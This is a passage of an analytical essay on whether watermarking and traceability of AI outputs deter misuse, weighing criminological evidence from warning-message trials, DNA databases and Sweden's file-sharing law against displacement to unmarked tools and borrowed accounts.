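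Suppose a fraudster reads that a voice-cloning service marks its recordings, and guesses that each misuse carries a 20 per cent chance of being caught. He holds this guess about as firmly as if he had watched ten people try and seen two of them caught. He then misuses the service ten times without being caught. These ten new cases count as much as the ten imagined ones, so their weight, w, is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5, and his estimate falls to 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0, or 10 per cent. If investigators catch him after the eleventh misuse, that one case has a weight of only 1/21, and his estimate rises to about 14 per cent, which is still below his original 20 per cent. If they had caught him the first time, his estimate would have risen to about 27 per cent.

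This can happen even when tracing works fairly well. If the real chance of being caught is 5 per cent for each misuse, about 60 per cent of people will get through ten misuses without being caught (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Slow investigations make the problem worse, because a fraudster whom investigators take three months to identify will count each fraud he commits in that time as evidence that he is safe.

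Anwar and Loughran (2011) tested a model of this kind in *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders*. Their data came from a project that followed 1,354 young offenders, most of them guilty of felonies, in Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years. Offenders who committed one crime and were arrested for it raised their estimate of the risk by 6.3 per cent compared with those who committed one and were not arrested. Experienced offenders responded less to an arrest, as the model predicts. Loughran, Brame and colleagues (2015) summarised the project's findings in *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*. They add that undetected crimes lowered the perceived risk. The most frequent offenders saw the least risk, and the gap between them and the others had not closed after three years.

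An early response should therefore change how risky misuse seems to a user more than a late one. If a company suspends an account after its first fraudulent recording, the user is still unsure of the risk, but by the fiftieth the user has plenty of evidence that misuse is usually safe. Being caught for one offence may also make others seem riskier. Anwar and Loughran found that an arrest for an aggressive crime also raised the risk that young people saw in crimes committed for money, although perhaps by slightly less.

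A change in belief does not always change behaviour. The young offenders who put the risk below 30 per cent offended about as much whatever their exact estimate. Between 30 and 90 per cent, offending fell steadily as the perceived risk rose, and above 90 per cent it fell faster. If fraudsters behaved the same way, the man in the example would have been as likely to carry on if he put the risk at 20 per cent as if he put it at 10.

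However, uncertainty seemed to strengthen deterrence when the perceived risk was low. For crimes that bring in money, perceived risk had a stronger effect on young people who were less sure of it. Loughran and colleagues connect this with an argument by Lawrence Sherman, who led the Minneapolis patrol experiment, that police can't make punishment likely everywhere but can make it unpredictable. An AI service could similarly investigate a changing selection of outputs without revealing which, instead of applying a fixed rule that users could learn. These results come from teenagers who had mostly committed serious offences, and adults who plan frauds may react differently.

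### Warnings at the moment of choice

Users can't see a hidden mark, so the most direct remedy is to show them a message just before they act. Jeremy Prichard and colleagues in Australia have tested such messages on people looking for sexual material at or near the edge of the law. They built a working fitness website aimed at young men and placed advertisements on it for fake pornography sites. When a visitor clicked on an advertisement, a computer randomly sent him either straight to the fake site's entrance page or to a full-screen warning first. The researchers then recorded whether he tried to enter. The visitors did not know they were in an experiment.

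*Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021), the first trial, used an advertisement for "barely legal" pornography as a legal stand-in for child abuse material. The trial had 419 participants and four warnings. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime prevention programmes, gives the wording. One warning read, "Police may obtain IP addresses to track users" (an IP address is the number that identifies an internet connection). Another said that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest. The other two cited health professionals on possible harm to the viewer or to the women shown.

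A second trial, *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022), advertised free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. This is closer to the misuse of AI to make sexual images of real people. The warning said that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. One version added a short animation in which a man uploads a picture and police arrest him. A third trial, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024), returned to the "barely legal" site and compared a deterrent message with messages that encouraged people to seek help.

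| Trial | Warning | Tried to enter after the warning | Tried to enter with no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" site, 419 people | Police may trace users | 51% | 73% |
| | Viewing may be illegal and lead to arrest | 48% | 73% |
| | Harm to viewers or to the women shown | Up to 62% | 73% |
| Image-sharing site, 528 people | Sharing may be a crime, text only | 43% | 60% |
| | The same text, with an animated arrest | 38% | 60% |
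| "Barely legal" site, 474 people | Deterrent message with a picture | 35% | About 75% |
| | Encouragement to seek help | Up to 47% | About 75% |

The warning about tracing cut attempts by 22 percentage points, or about 30 per cent, which is a large effect for one sentence shown to people who were about to act. It did slightly better than the two messages about harm, but even its 11-point lead over the weaker one could well be chance, because each of these groups had between 65 and 81 people. The message about illegality did at least as well as the one about tracing, and in the third trial the encouragement to seek help also worked.

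Some of the effect may come from the interruption itself. The control group saw no message, so the trials cannot separate the fear of being traced from the pause that any full-screen notice creates. If the weaker harm message worked only by interrupting people, interruption would account for half of the 22 points. The trials also measured only a single click on one site, and someone who turned back could have looked for similar material elsewhere.

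A much larger experiment took place on the dark web, where the threat of tracing is hardly credible because people connect through Tor, a network that conceals their IP addresses. Ahmia, a dark web search engine, blocks searches for child sexual abuse material and shows a warning with a link to anonymous help. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) reports that this happened more than 3 million times in 140 days in 2025, and that 12 per cent of the warnings led to a click on the link. Every warning tested produced more clicks than a neutral message. The accompanying paper, *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking in a Large-Scale Dark Web CSAM Intervention* (2026), suggests that warnings may work there for reasons other than fear of detection, for example by making it harder for people to justify the search to themselves.

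A click on a help page does not show that someone stopped searching. Still, the result suggests that a well-written warning could discourage some misuse of an AI service even if the service could not trace anyone. That part of the effect should not be attributed to a traceability mandate. After the researchers redesigned and rotated the messages, the share of warnings that led to a click rose from about 9 to about 16 per cent. Protect Children recommends changing the messages regularly so that people do not get used to them. India's three-monthly notices to users could lose their effect for the same reason if the text never changed.

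### Warnings to hackers and their customers

Warnings have done less to stop people who have already begun an offence. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set up computers for hackers to break into, some of which displayed a warning once an intruder was inside. They recorded 1,058 break-ins on 86 computers in one experiment and 3,768 break-ins on 502 computers in another. The warning shortened intruders' visits but did not make them leave at once or come back less often. On repeat visits, it shortened the stay less on computers with a fast connection, which are presumably more useful to a hacker.

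Two later studies looked at what intruders did once they were inside a system. Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of a surveillance banner in an attacked computer system*, found that a message about surveillance made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first visits, and called the support for deterrence modest. Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, found that a warning reduced commands from intruders with limited access but had no effect on those with full administrator powers, who could do the most damage.

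This is a limited kind of deterrence, in which people offend more cautiously instead of giving up. A warned AI user might likewise make fewer fakes in one session or take more care to avoid being traced. A provider that counted only the number of abusive outputs could mistake either response for a loss of interest in misuse.

Police have also tried to reach people before they buy an attack. Booters typically charge $10 to $20 a month, and many of their customers are young and have little technical skill. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for Google advertisements telling people in the UK who searched for such services that the attacks were illegal. The number of attacks stopped growing in the UK during the campaign, while Collier and colleagues found no such change in comparable countries, including France, Germany and the United States.

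Later campaigns did not clearly repeat this success. In *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) studied seven campaigns in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Portugal, comparing changes in recorded attacks in places and periods with and without advertisements. The results were mixed, and they concluded that the campaigns were not clearly effective in the short term. The British result came from one campaign in one country, so something else happening in the UK at the time could have contributed to it.

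The National Crime Agency has since tried to make buyers doubt the sellers. According to CircleID (2023), it set up fake booter websites that collected information about would-be customers and reminded them that the attacks were illegal. A buyer who knows about this cannot be sure that a site is genuine. Police could also set up fake sites that promise untraceable deepfakes, which would restore some of the risk of looking for an unmarked tool. But they would have to keep doing it. Cambridge researchers who study the booter market wrote in *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025) that police probably cannot eliminate these services for good, but can push them back "wave after wave".

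### What offenders say about the risk

Offenders' accounts suggest that many never think about being traced, or think about it and carry on. *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* reports what people who had viewed illegal images of children said after their arrest. Most had never come across an online message meant to deter them (14 people), and most had never come across an offline one (15 people). Those who had seen messages said they did not work, and one who remembered a warning about illegal images said, "I carried on."

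These interviews could not include anyone whom a warning had stopped, because such people would not have been arrested. Protect Children surveyed a wider group of more than 6,000 people who were searching for abuse material. Among those who had seen a warning, 17 per cent said they had clicked for help or information, and three in four said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. Some of those three in four may have reflected and then continued. The share of people whom warnings stop is probably somewhere between what the interviews and the survey suggest.

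People who sell illegal services may be more confident than their customers that they won't be caught. Collier and colleagues cite interviews from 2014 in which booter operators were unconcerned about the police. Several major police operations came later, so this lack of concern may have been reasonable at the time.

None of these people were misusing AI, and the comparison fits some kinds of misuse better than others. Tyler concludes that deterrence works for crimes that people commit for money, but not for those that express emotion or happen in the heat of the moment. The *Annual Review of Criminology* article similarly finds that perceived risk has less influence when people are highly emotional or with friends. Traceability is therefore more likely to deter a fraudster who clones voices for a living than someone who, in a rage, makes a sexual deepfake of a former partner, or a boy who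 makes one of a classmate to amuse his friends.

Teenagers may also be harder to convince. Prichard and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Zaikina-Montgomery in which adolescents rated the warning "police may be called" as less effective than adults did. One suggested explanation was that the adolescents knew more about technology and did not believe the warning. A school that wants to discourage deepfakes might do better to describe a real case in which it identified a pupil than to repeat a general threat.

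### The effect on lawful users

A warning meant for fraudsters also reaches lawful users, some of whom may hold back because they dislike being watched or fear that someone will misunderstand what they are doing.

British age checks on pornography sites give a rough idea of how lawful users respond to having to prove something about themselves. In *A Timely Exploratory Study of Young Adults' Psychosexual Responses*, some young adults said they now watched less, and one explained that it "feels like too much effort". They also described shame or discomfort. Others avoided the checks with a VPN, which made them appear to be in another country. These are individual accounts, so they don't show how common each response was.

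An AI service that verified its users' identities, as Chinese law requires, would put them through similar effort and embarrassment. A watermark takes no effort from users, so it should discourage fewer of them unless they worry that it could be traced to them. That worry would be reasonable for someone who used AI to disguise their writing style in an anonymous complaint about an employer.

Even if a warning discourages only a small share of lawful users, that could be many people, because lawful users greatly outnumber misusers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a voice service has 10 million users and 10,000 of them misuse it. If a warning stops 30 per cent of the misusers, it stops 3,000 people. If it also discourages 1 per cent of the lawful users, that is about 100,000 people, or 33 for every misuser stopped. Many of them would lose very little, perhaps a comic birthday message,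 so comparing the number of people isn't enough to show whether the warning is worthwhile.

The service could discourage fewer lawful users by warning only people who ask to clone someone else's voice. If 5 per cent of lawful users and nearly all misusers ask to do this, the same warning would discourage about 5,000 lawful users and still stop almost 3,000 misusers. Ahmia already limits its warnings to searches that its filters block, and Protect Children recommends making such filters more precise.

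## How offenders would avoid being traced

Someone who sees a warning on one AI service can heed it, ignore it, or look for a service without one. People who want to misuse AI anonymously can use a tool that doesn't mark its output, use someone else's account, or weaken the mark afterwards.

The choice depends partly on price. The fraudster from the earlier examples stands to gain $800, and tracing raises his expected cost of punishment from $500 to $1,000. If he can avoid the trace for less than $300, the fraud is still profitable, because his expected punishment stays at $500. He needs only one way to avoid the trace, so the price of the cheapest one limits how much tracing can deter him.

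### Tools that leave no mark

The clearest evidence of avoidance concerns offenders who use AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes such images, calls open-source models these offenders' "tool of choice" in its report *Harm without limits* (2026). Its analysts have seen members of dark web forums advise one another against cloud services, which run on a company's computers, and some forums ban anyone who tries to use them. Members say they worry about surveillance, stored data and being linked to the activity.

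These observations predate the European marking rule, so the offenders were reacting to ordinary company records, not watermarks. The first three steps of the four-step argument for deterrence held, since offenders could be identified, knew it, and judged the risk too high. The fourth step failed because they moved to another tool instead of stopping. Forum posts overstate this failure somewhat, since anyone who gave up altogether would have had no reason to keep posting.

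Offenders also have reasons besides fear of tracing to prefer these models, which run offline and without anyone moderating requests. Someone mainstream services refuse to serve would need a different tool even if no service could trace its users.

The foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, but the share made with models on private computers is hard to measure because no company has a record of their use. Files made with such models sometimes contain metadata that names the software, but users can remove it, and much of the material circulates in private channels. It is still fair to read "tool of choice" as "most" for this kind of misuse. "Most" would be a poor guess for cloned voices or student essays, because mainstream services produce speech and essays for millions of lawful users and often can't tell a harmful request from a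 harmless one.

Misuse can also grow quickly once a capable unmarked tool exists. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. The foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025, but also that the totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

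Offenders who switch to an open model mainly give up some quality. The Internet Watch Foundation cites an estimate that open models are several months behind commercial cloud services, and experts who expect the gap to narrow. For many purposes, a delay of several months hardly matters. The fake Biden message was made with the commercial technology of January 2024, so with a lag of that length, open models can produce equally good voices by late 2026.

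Like open models, "nudify" apps are unmarked tools. Their only purpose is to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude, and they take almost no skill to use. In a Spanish case from 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of such apps, and investigators linked 11 boys to making or circulating the pictures. In South Korea in 2024, sexual deepfakes spread through more than 200 schools and universities and through the military, and over 80 per cent of the people arrested were teenagers. The foundation adds that single applications now do what used to take several tools and some technical knowledge.

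The operator of an app built for abuse has little reason to mark its output, even where the law requires it. The app's customers may still be traceable, because the operator may hold payment details and records of what each person made. But the operator may be abroad and unwilling to help, which makes those records hard to get. When someone runs a model on their own computer, no operator holds such records.

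When a fake carries no mark, investigators fall back on software that looks for signs of AI in the content. Zhao and colleagues report that the error rates of such detectors are typically at least one in 1,000, and that most of them cannot identify the model version or the user. Even Pindrop's analysis of the Biden recording identified only the service used to make it, not the user.

However, switching tools removes only this one line of evidence. Investigators reached Steve Kramer through the phone network, and they would have reached him just as easily if the magician had used an unmarked voice model. Fraudsters must also collect money and blackmailers must contact their victims, which can also expose them. Switching tools protects offenders best when they can publish a fake and have no further contact with anyone.

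### Accounts in another person's name

Tracing an output through a provider's log leads to an account, which may not belong to the person who misused it. Kramer didn't need a false identity because he paid someone else to make the recording, but that person was a witness and later named him. Someone who uses a stranger's stolen account doesn't leave that kind of witness, and the trace leads to a victim of identity theft.

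It is hard to know how often offenders use false identities. Providers can count only the ones they discover, so their figures are a minimum, and a rise may mean that checks have improved. A member of the public told the Internet Watch Foundation about a seller who advertised sexual AI videos of minors on Telegram, a messaging service, using multiple accounts, so closing one would have had little effect on the seller.

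Even a modest share of borrowed accounts would make offenders harder to find. In the best case of an earlier example, investigators could trace 72 per cent of harmful fakes to an account. If a quarter of those accounts belonged to someone else, investigators would reach the right person directly for 54 per cent of all harmful fakes. For another 18 per cent, they would start with a helper or an innocent account holder.

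Identity checks make it harder to open a false account. ElevenLabs' credit card requirement or China's identity rules would stop someone who had only a throwaway email address. They are less likely to stop a professional fraudster, since many frauds already depend on other people's names and payment details.

Even stricter checks that work well can fail to deter an offender who has another way to avoid being traced. Suppose a fraudster would give up if avoiding a trace cost him $300. A false account costs him $20, and an open model costs him the equivalent of $100 in effort and lost quality, so he uses the false account. If a stricter check raises the price of the account to $500, he will switch to the open model. His cost of avoiding a trace will have risen only from $20 to $100, which is too little to make him give up.

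### Marks that fade

Marks often fail even when no one tries to remove them. OpenAI warns that uploading a file or changing its format can destroy metadata, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Claude's watermark may be undetectable in text mixed with other writing. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the European Code of Practice states that no single method is reliable enough. The Code also requires marks to withstand deliberate removal, but this requirement is not evidence that they can.

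Adding a second mark to a picture helps mainly when marks are lost by accident. Suppose a picture's metadata survives ordinary handling 30 per cent of the time, its watermark survives 70 per cent of the time, and the two fail independently. At least one then survives in 1 − (0.70 × 0.30), or 79 per cent of cases. Someone trying to avoid being traced will try to remove both, so the failures are no longer independent and the second mark adds less.

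An offender who alters a file may not know whether the watermark is gone, or whether the provider has kept a log or fingerprint that would still match. This uncertainty should worry a careful fraudster more than a student, who may destroy the watermark without thinking about it just by rewriting the essay.

### How often crime moves elsewhere

Criminologists have long asked whether preventing crime in one place moves it to another. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of practical measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the 574 observations from these evaluations. In 27 per cent, the benefit spread to places or crimes the measure had not targeted. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure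 had achieved.

The 26 per cent measures how often researchers saw signs of displacement, not the share of prevented crimes that happened somewhere else. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or a spread of benefits, and it recommends treating the results as a general guide.

Street crime depends on convenient opportunities, so it often doesn't move elsewhere when it is blocked. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), from the European Union's crime prevention network (EUCPN), argues that many offenders who lose an easy target can be expected to give up instead of finding another victim, target or method. For example, a burglar who targets a deserted industrial estate may not know of another as good.

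Switching is usually easier online because the offender doesn't have to travel or learn an unfamiliar area, and may find another service with a single search. The offender can also still target the same victim. A watermark on one voice service doesn't protect someone whose voice a fraudster can clone with another, whereas a better lock protects a particular building whatever tools the burglar brings.

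Workarounds also spread faster in AI misuse than in street crime. In December 2025, Internet Watch Foundation analysts found 202 customised models for making abuse images on one dark web forum, and some threads where offenders share models had tens of thousands of views. One skilled person can make switching easy for many unskilled ones, which is rarely true of burglary. Displacement is therefore probably more common in AI misuse than the street studies suggest.

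A shift to other tools would be easy to miss. Suppose marks reduce misuse on mainstream services from 1,000 cases to 700, while misuse with other tools rises from 500 to 700. An evaluator who looked only at the mainstream services would see a fall of 30 per cent. But total misuse would have fallen only from 1,500 to 1,400, or about 7 per cent, because 200 of the 300 cases had moved to other tools.

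Marking the text of some AI systems could also deter misuse of others. A person who hears that ChatGPT and Claude mark their text may assume that every AI system does, and avoid misusing one that doesn't. Forum members who compare tools would not make that assumption.

### What users do when a service starts marking

OpenAI had reason to fear that watermarking would drive away lawful users. When it surveyed ChatGPT users in April 2023, nearly 30 per cent said they would use the product less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. *4th August 2024* (Willison, 2024) quotes this result from a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents. In the same survey, 69 per cent expected cheating-detection technology to lead to false accusations. A separate survey that OpenAI commissioned found that people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. People could support detection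 and still avoid a watermarked product, since they may want to know when others use AI without revealing their own use.

Willison, a software developer and blogger, concluded that watermarking was ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, because anyone determined to cheat could choose among several capable models that didn't watermark their output. That was a strong argument in 2024, and as late as November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* found a text watermark at Google but none at Anthropic or OpenAI.

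Anthropic has marked text since August 2026. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that OpenAI will mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in the EU, although OpenAI's own tests show that editing can weaken the mark. For images, OpenAI combines content credentials with Google's watermark, SynthID. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, also lists ElevenLabs, Apple and NVIDIA among the companies Google has been working with to promote trust across platforms.

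This weakens Willison's argument but doesn't defeat it. A user who leaves one large service because of its watermark may now find another watermark at the next, so the unmarked rival that the survey assumed is harder to find. Considerable gaps remain. OpenAI plans to mark text in the EU, but developers who build its models into their own software can choose whether to opt in, and open models are still available everywhere.

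Customers' reaction to Claude's watermark gives a first indication of how many people actually leave. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) summarises Business Insider's interviews with four people who had cancelled, and notes that dozens more had announced cancellations on X. Anthropic said it had seen no overall increase in cancellations. That is far from the survey's 30 per cent, but the two are only loosely comparable. The survey asked about using a product less, which need not involve cancelling, and Anthropic was describing its own business within days of the announcement.

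The people who complained mostly seem to have been lawful users who worried that a client or university might mistake their own writing for Claude's because they had used Claude to proofread or translate it. Ubergizmo's *Claude AI Faces Wave Of Cancellations Over New Invisible Watermark Feature* (2026) mentions market analysts who think the rules may push users towards open models, particularly Chinese ones, that run on private hardware. If many do switch, companies and volunteers will have more reason to make those models easy to use, which would also make them easier to misuse.

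None of these figures measures how many misusers would switch. Misusers are probably more likely to switch than ordinary customers, because people with something to hide have a stronger motive to leave than people who merely dislike being marked.

### Why small obstacles might still work

Supporters of mandates can accept most of this and reply that the typical offender is not careful. Kramer left a trail of emails and payments, and the South Korean arrests were mostly of teenagers. In the Australian trials by Prichard and colleagues, a single warning turned some visitors away. If a warning can do that, having to find a new tool, accept worse results and trust an unknown website should stop some people too.

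Watermarks are more likely to help trace careless offenders when the easiest tool is one that marks its outputs. Someone who wants to clone a voice or write an essay can start with a well-known service, and a careless person will probably stay there. Watermarks are much less likely to help with sexual images, because the easiest tool is often an app made for the purpose, and a boy who uses one to humiliate a classmate avoids the mainstream services' watermarks without thinking about them.

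The table gives rough estimates of how many people in each group would use each method of avoiding being traced if they expected mainstream services to trace their users. "Most" means more than half, "some" means between a tenth and a half, and "few" means less than a tenth. People can use more than one method. Only the first row is based on direct observation of offenders avoiding a trace, and the others are judgements from the evidence above.

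| Group | Unmarked tool | Someone else's account | Weakened mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of child abuse images on dark web forums | Most, already | Few | Few |
| Professional fraudsters | Some | Some | Some |
| Teenagers who make sexual fakes of classmates | Most, usually for other reasons | Few | Few |
| Students who hand in AI-written essays | Some | Few | Some, often through ordinary rewriting |
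| People who stage a single hoax | Few | Some, including through a hired helper | Few |

A mandate is therefore most likely to deter hoaxers, students and less professional fraudsters. Its effect on them depends on how much easier it is to use services that mark their outputs than to use the alternatives, and that advantage shrinks each time someone packages an open model as a simple app.

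## What happened when other activities were made traceable

DNA databases provide the best evidence that tracing people after an offence can deter them, partly because a burglar cannot change their DNA the way a fraudster can switch to a voice tool that leaves no mark. Most research on detective work, however, finds little deterrent effect. Laws that made file sharing and online comments traceable had weaker, shorter-lived or less certain effects than DNA databases did.

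### Denmark's DNA database

A DNA database stores profiles of known people alongside profiles from traces found at crime scenes. If a person's profile matches a trace, police have a suspect they might otherwise never have considered. Much like a generation log, the database helps only after an offence, and only if the offender left a readable trace and already has an entry.

Denmark set up its DNA database in 2000, but only for suspects in the most serious crimes, and only when the profile was essential to an investigation. In May 2005 its parliament opened the database to anyone charged with an offence that carried a maximum sentence of 18 months or more, including burglary and simple assault. The change was delayed because police stations were short of staff over the summer holidays and had not yet stocked the extra sampling kits. Police added 4 per cent of young men facing charges to the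 database in May and almost 40 per cent in October.

*The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021) compared men by the date of their charge rather than by whether they were registered, because the men whom police chose to register may have been more likely to reoffend anyway. Men charged in the spring of 2005 were much like men charged that autumn, except that far more of the autumn group entered the database. The study covered 66,911 charges against men aged 18 to 30, from two years before the reform to two years after it. It left out the summer of 2005 and allowed for gradual trends in reoffending.

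After the reform, the share of men convicted of a new crime within a year was about 2.3 percentage points lower than the earlier trend implied. The reform had added only about 35 more men in every 100 to the database. If it affected nobody else, reoffending among those 35 fell by 2.3 ÷ 0.35, or about 6.5 percentage points. Before the reform, 15.3 per cent of men had a new conviction within a year, so registration cut reoffending by about 42 per cent.

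This reasoning fails if something else changed in the same months. Anker and colleagues found no meaningful difference between men charged before and after the reform in age, income or criminal record that would make the later group less likely to reoffend. When they repeated the analysis as if the reform had happened in other years, they found no effect. Reports of crime to the police also fell by about 5 per cent after the reform, and reports of burglary by 5 to 10 per cent. Those figures include unsolved crimes, so they would not have fallen if offenders had only become better at avoiding being caught.

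### How much crime fell for each extra chance of being caught

Convictions understate how much a DNA database deters crime, because registered men may commit fewer crimes but police also catch them more often when they do offend. Anker and colleagues separated the two effects by looking at how quickly police brought charges. Laboratories needed up to four weeks to process a sample, so a charge within three weeks of a crime almost certainly did not come from a database match.

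Convictions that followed these fast charges fell by 43 per cent in the first year. Convictions that followed slower charges hardly changed, as one would expect if registered men committed fewer crimes but police solved more of them. From the two patterns, Anker and colleagues estimated that each registered man committed about 0.52 fewer crimes over three years, compared with 1.63 without registration. That is a fall of 32 per cent. Meanwhile, the chance that police would identify the offender in a given crime rose from about 40 to about 45 per cent, which is a relative increase of about 12 per cent. The elasticity is therefore:

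−32 ÷ 12 ≈ −2.7

A 1 per cent rise in the chance of being caught cut crime by about 2.7 per cent. Earlier studies of police hiring found that a 1 per cent rise in the number of officers cut crime by between 0.1 and 2 per cent, but they did not measure how crime responds to the chance of being caught.

The Danish figure depends on what offenders believed. The calculation uses the real increase in risk, but television crime dramas may have led some men to think that DNA made them much easier to catch than it did. If they believed that the risk had risen by 24 per cent instead of 12, the elasticity with respect to their beliefs would be only −32 ÷ 24, or about −1.3. These men also started from a chance of about 40 per cent of being identified for each crime, far above what most people who misuse AI anonymously are likely to face. (That figure leaves out offences such as bicycle theft, which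 police almost never solve.)

How well the effect lasted is less clear. Two years after the charge, registration had lowered the share of men with a new conviction by 7.5 points, from 29.8 per cent without it. After three years the reduction was 4.7 points, from 37.5 per cent, and chance could more easily explain it. In relative terms, the reduction shrank from 42 per cent to 25 and then to 13. Some of that decline comes from the method. Men who had escaped registration in early 2005 often entered the database when they next faced charges, so the comparison group gradually became more like the registered one.

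Registration cut reconvictions within a year by 71 per cent among men facing their first charge and by 30 per cent among those with earlier charges. Most of the effect came from men aged 18 to 23. Registered men in that age group spent more time in education over the next four years, while those aged 24 to 30 spent about four more months in work. Study or a job may have helped to keep them from reoffending after the initial fear wore off.

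The men knew police had their DNA, because someone had taken a sample. They also had no easy way to avoid leaving it at a crime scene. Gloves prevent fingerprints, but people constantly shed skin cells, and Anker and colleagues think only the most sophisticated offenders would bleach the scene. Matches between people and crime scenes rose steeply after the reform, so most offenders evidently did not find a way around it. A watermark lacks both advantages, because users can't see it and can sometimes remove it by rewriting the text.

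Another difference is that everyone in the Danish study had already faced a criminal charge. An AI provider marks the output of all its users, most of whom have never had contact with the police. Anker and colleagues warn against applying their results to the whole population.

### DNA databases in seven American states

American states began to collect offenders' DNA in 1988 and extended their laws at different times. *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime* (Doleac, 2016) used records from seven states to compare people released just before and just after a law began to require a sample from them. Among serious violent offenders, the requirement cut the share with a new conviction within five years by 4.5 percentage points, or 17 per cent. Among serious property offenders, it cut the share by 2.4 points, or 6 per cent, but that result was less certain.

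These percentages probably understate deterrence, because officials did not collect a sample from everyone required to give one, and people who gave one were easier to catch if they reoffended. Even so, the American effect looks much smaller than the Danish one. The American study followed people who had committed more serious crimes, and it followed them for longer. The Danish results also suggest that first-time offenders respond most.

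The American laboratories had large backlogs of unanalysed samples, and the database could not identify people until a laboratory had processed their samples. Doleac thinks it extremely unlikely that offenders knew about the backlogs, since even policymakers were unaware of them for years. Taking a sample may therefore have deterred people even when the database could not yet identify them, which fits the idea that offenders respond to how likely they think they are to be caught. There is some evidence, mostly anecdotal, that offenders understood what the samples were for. Police emphasised the purpose, and many offenders tried to avoid giving a sample.

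Doleac also looked at state crime rates and found that the growth of the average database between 2000 and 2010 reduced violent crime by 7 to 45 per cent and property crime by 5 to 35 per cent. Those ranges are too wide to show whether the benefit was modest or very large. The databases had no clear effect on burglary, perhaps because laboratories gave low priority to burglary samples. Arrest rates did not clearly change, which suggests that crime fell because people were deterred rather than because more of them were in prison.

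Other American results are less encouraging. An earlier version of *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime* found that violent offenders with DNA profiles were more likely to return to prison than similar offenders without them. This need not contradict the later finding, because returning to prison is a different measure from a new conviction, and better detection could raise it even if crime fell. Doleac also describes a Florida study by Bhati, which relied on strict assumptions and found that profiling reduced the risk of reoffending by 2 to 3 per cent for robbery and burglary but increased it for other crimes. The Danish evidence deserves more weight because it separates deterrence from detection.

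Where DNA profiling works, it is a cheap way to prevent crime. Doleac calculated that preventing a serious offence costs less than $600 with DNA profiles, about $7,600 with longer sentences and at least $26,300 with more police. These figures leave out the loss of privacy. In the American Economic Association's *Deterring crime with DNA databases* (2021), Doleac said that economists have no good way to measure that loss, but argued that cameras everywhere or time in prison would be more invasive.

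Making offenders' identities public seems to work less well than letting the police trace them. Doleac cites three studies that found public sex offender registers did not reduce reoffending by the people listed. The stigma may make it harder for them to return to ordinary life, and so give them less to lose by reoffending.

### Sweden's file-sharing law

A Swedish law of 2009, known as IPRED, is a closer parallel to AI tracing because it linked a digital file to an account and then to a person. People who share films and music through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, upload pieces of a file to others while they download it, so a copyright holder can see the IP addresses of their internet connections. Under IPRED, the copyright holder could take this evidence to court, and the court could order the internet provider to name the customer. An IP address, like a watermark, was useful only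 if the provider still had the matching record.

*Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010) reports that Swedish internet traffic fell by 40 per cent overnight when the law took effect on 1 April 2009. To rule out seasonal changes, they compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, where the law had not changed. Their final results, in *Piracy and music sales* (2014), show that the law reduced internet traffic by 16 per cent and increased music sales by 36 per cent over its first six months. Since traffic also includes email, news and other lawful uses, piracy must have fallen by more than 16 per cent. If file sharing made up half of all traffic, for example, it would have fallen by 32 per cent.

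After six months the law's effect had almost disappeared. TorrentFreak's *Anti-Piracy Law Boosted Music Sales, Plunged Internet Traffic* (2014) reports that internet traffic and sales of physical music returned to normal, and only the gain in digital sales remained. Adermon and Liang blame weak enforcement and conclude that a lasting effect probably requires convictions.

The law's slow enforcement supports that explanation. While preparing the law, officials had expected 400 to 800 cases a year. Five audiobook publishers brought the first case on the day the law took effect, but the internet provider appealed, and by October 2010 no court case had led to the release of anyone's identity. Sweden's Supreme Court then asked the European Court of Justice for a ruling, which held up the other cases too. Meanwhile, three internet providers announced they would destroy the records linking IP addresses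 to customers. File sharers who had stopped in April 2009 could see within months that nothing had happened to those who carried on.

Surveys suggest that some of the change may have lasted longer. Larsson, Svensson and De Kaminski (2012), in *Online Piracy, Anonymity and Social Change*, surveyed about 1,000 Swedes aged 15 to 25 on file sharing shortly before the law, about six months after it, and in early 2012.

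| | Early 2009, before the law | Late 2009 | Early 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shared files illegally | 22% | 39% | 38% |
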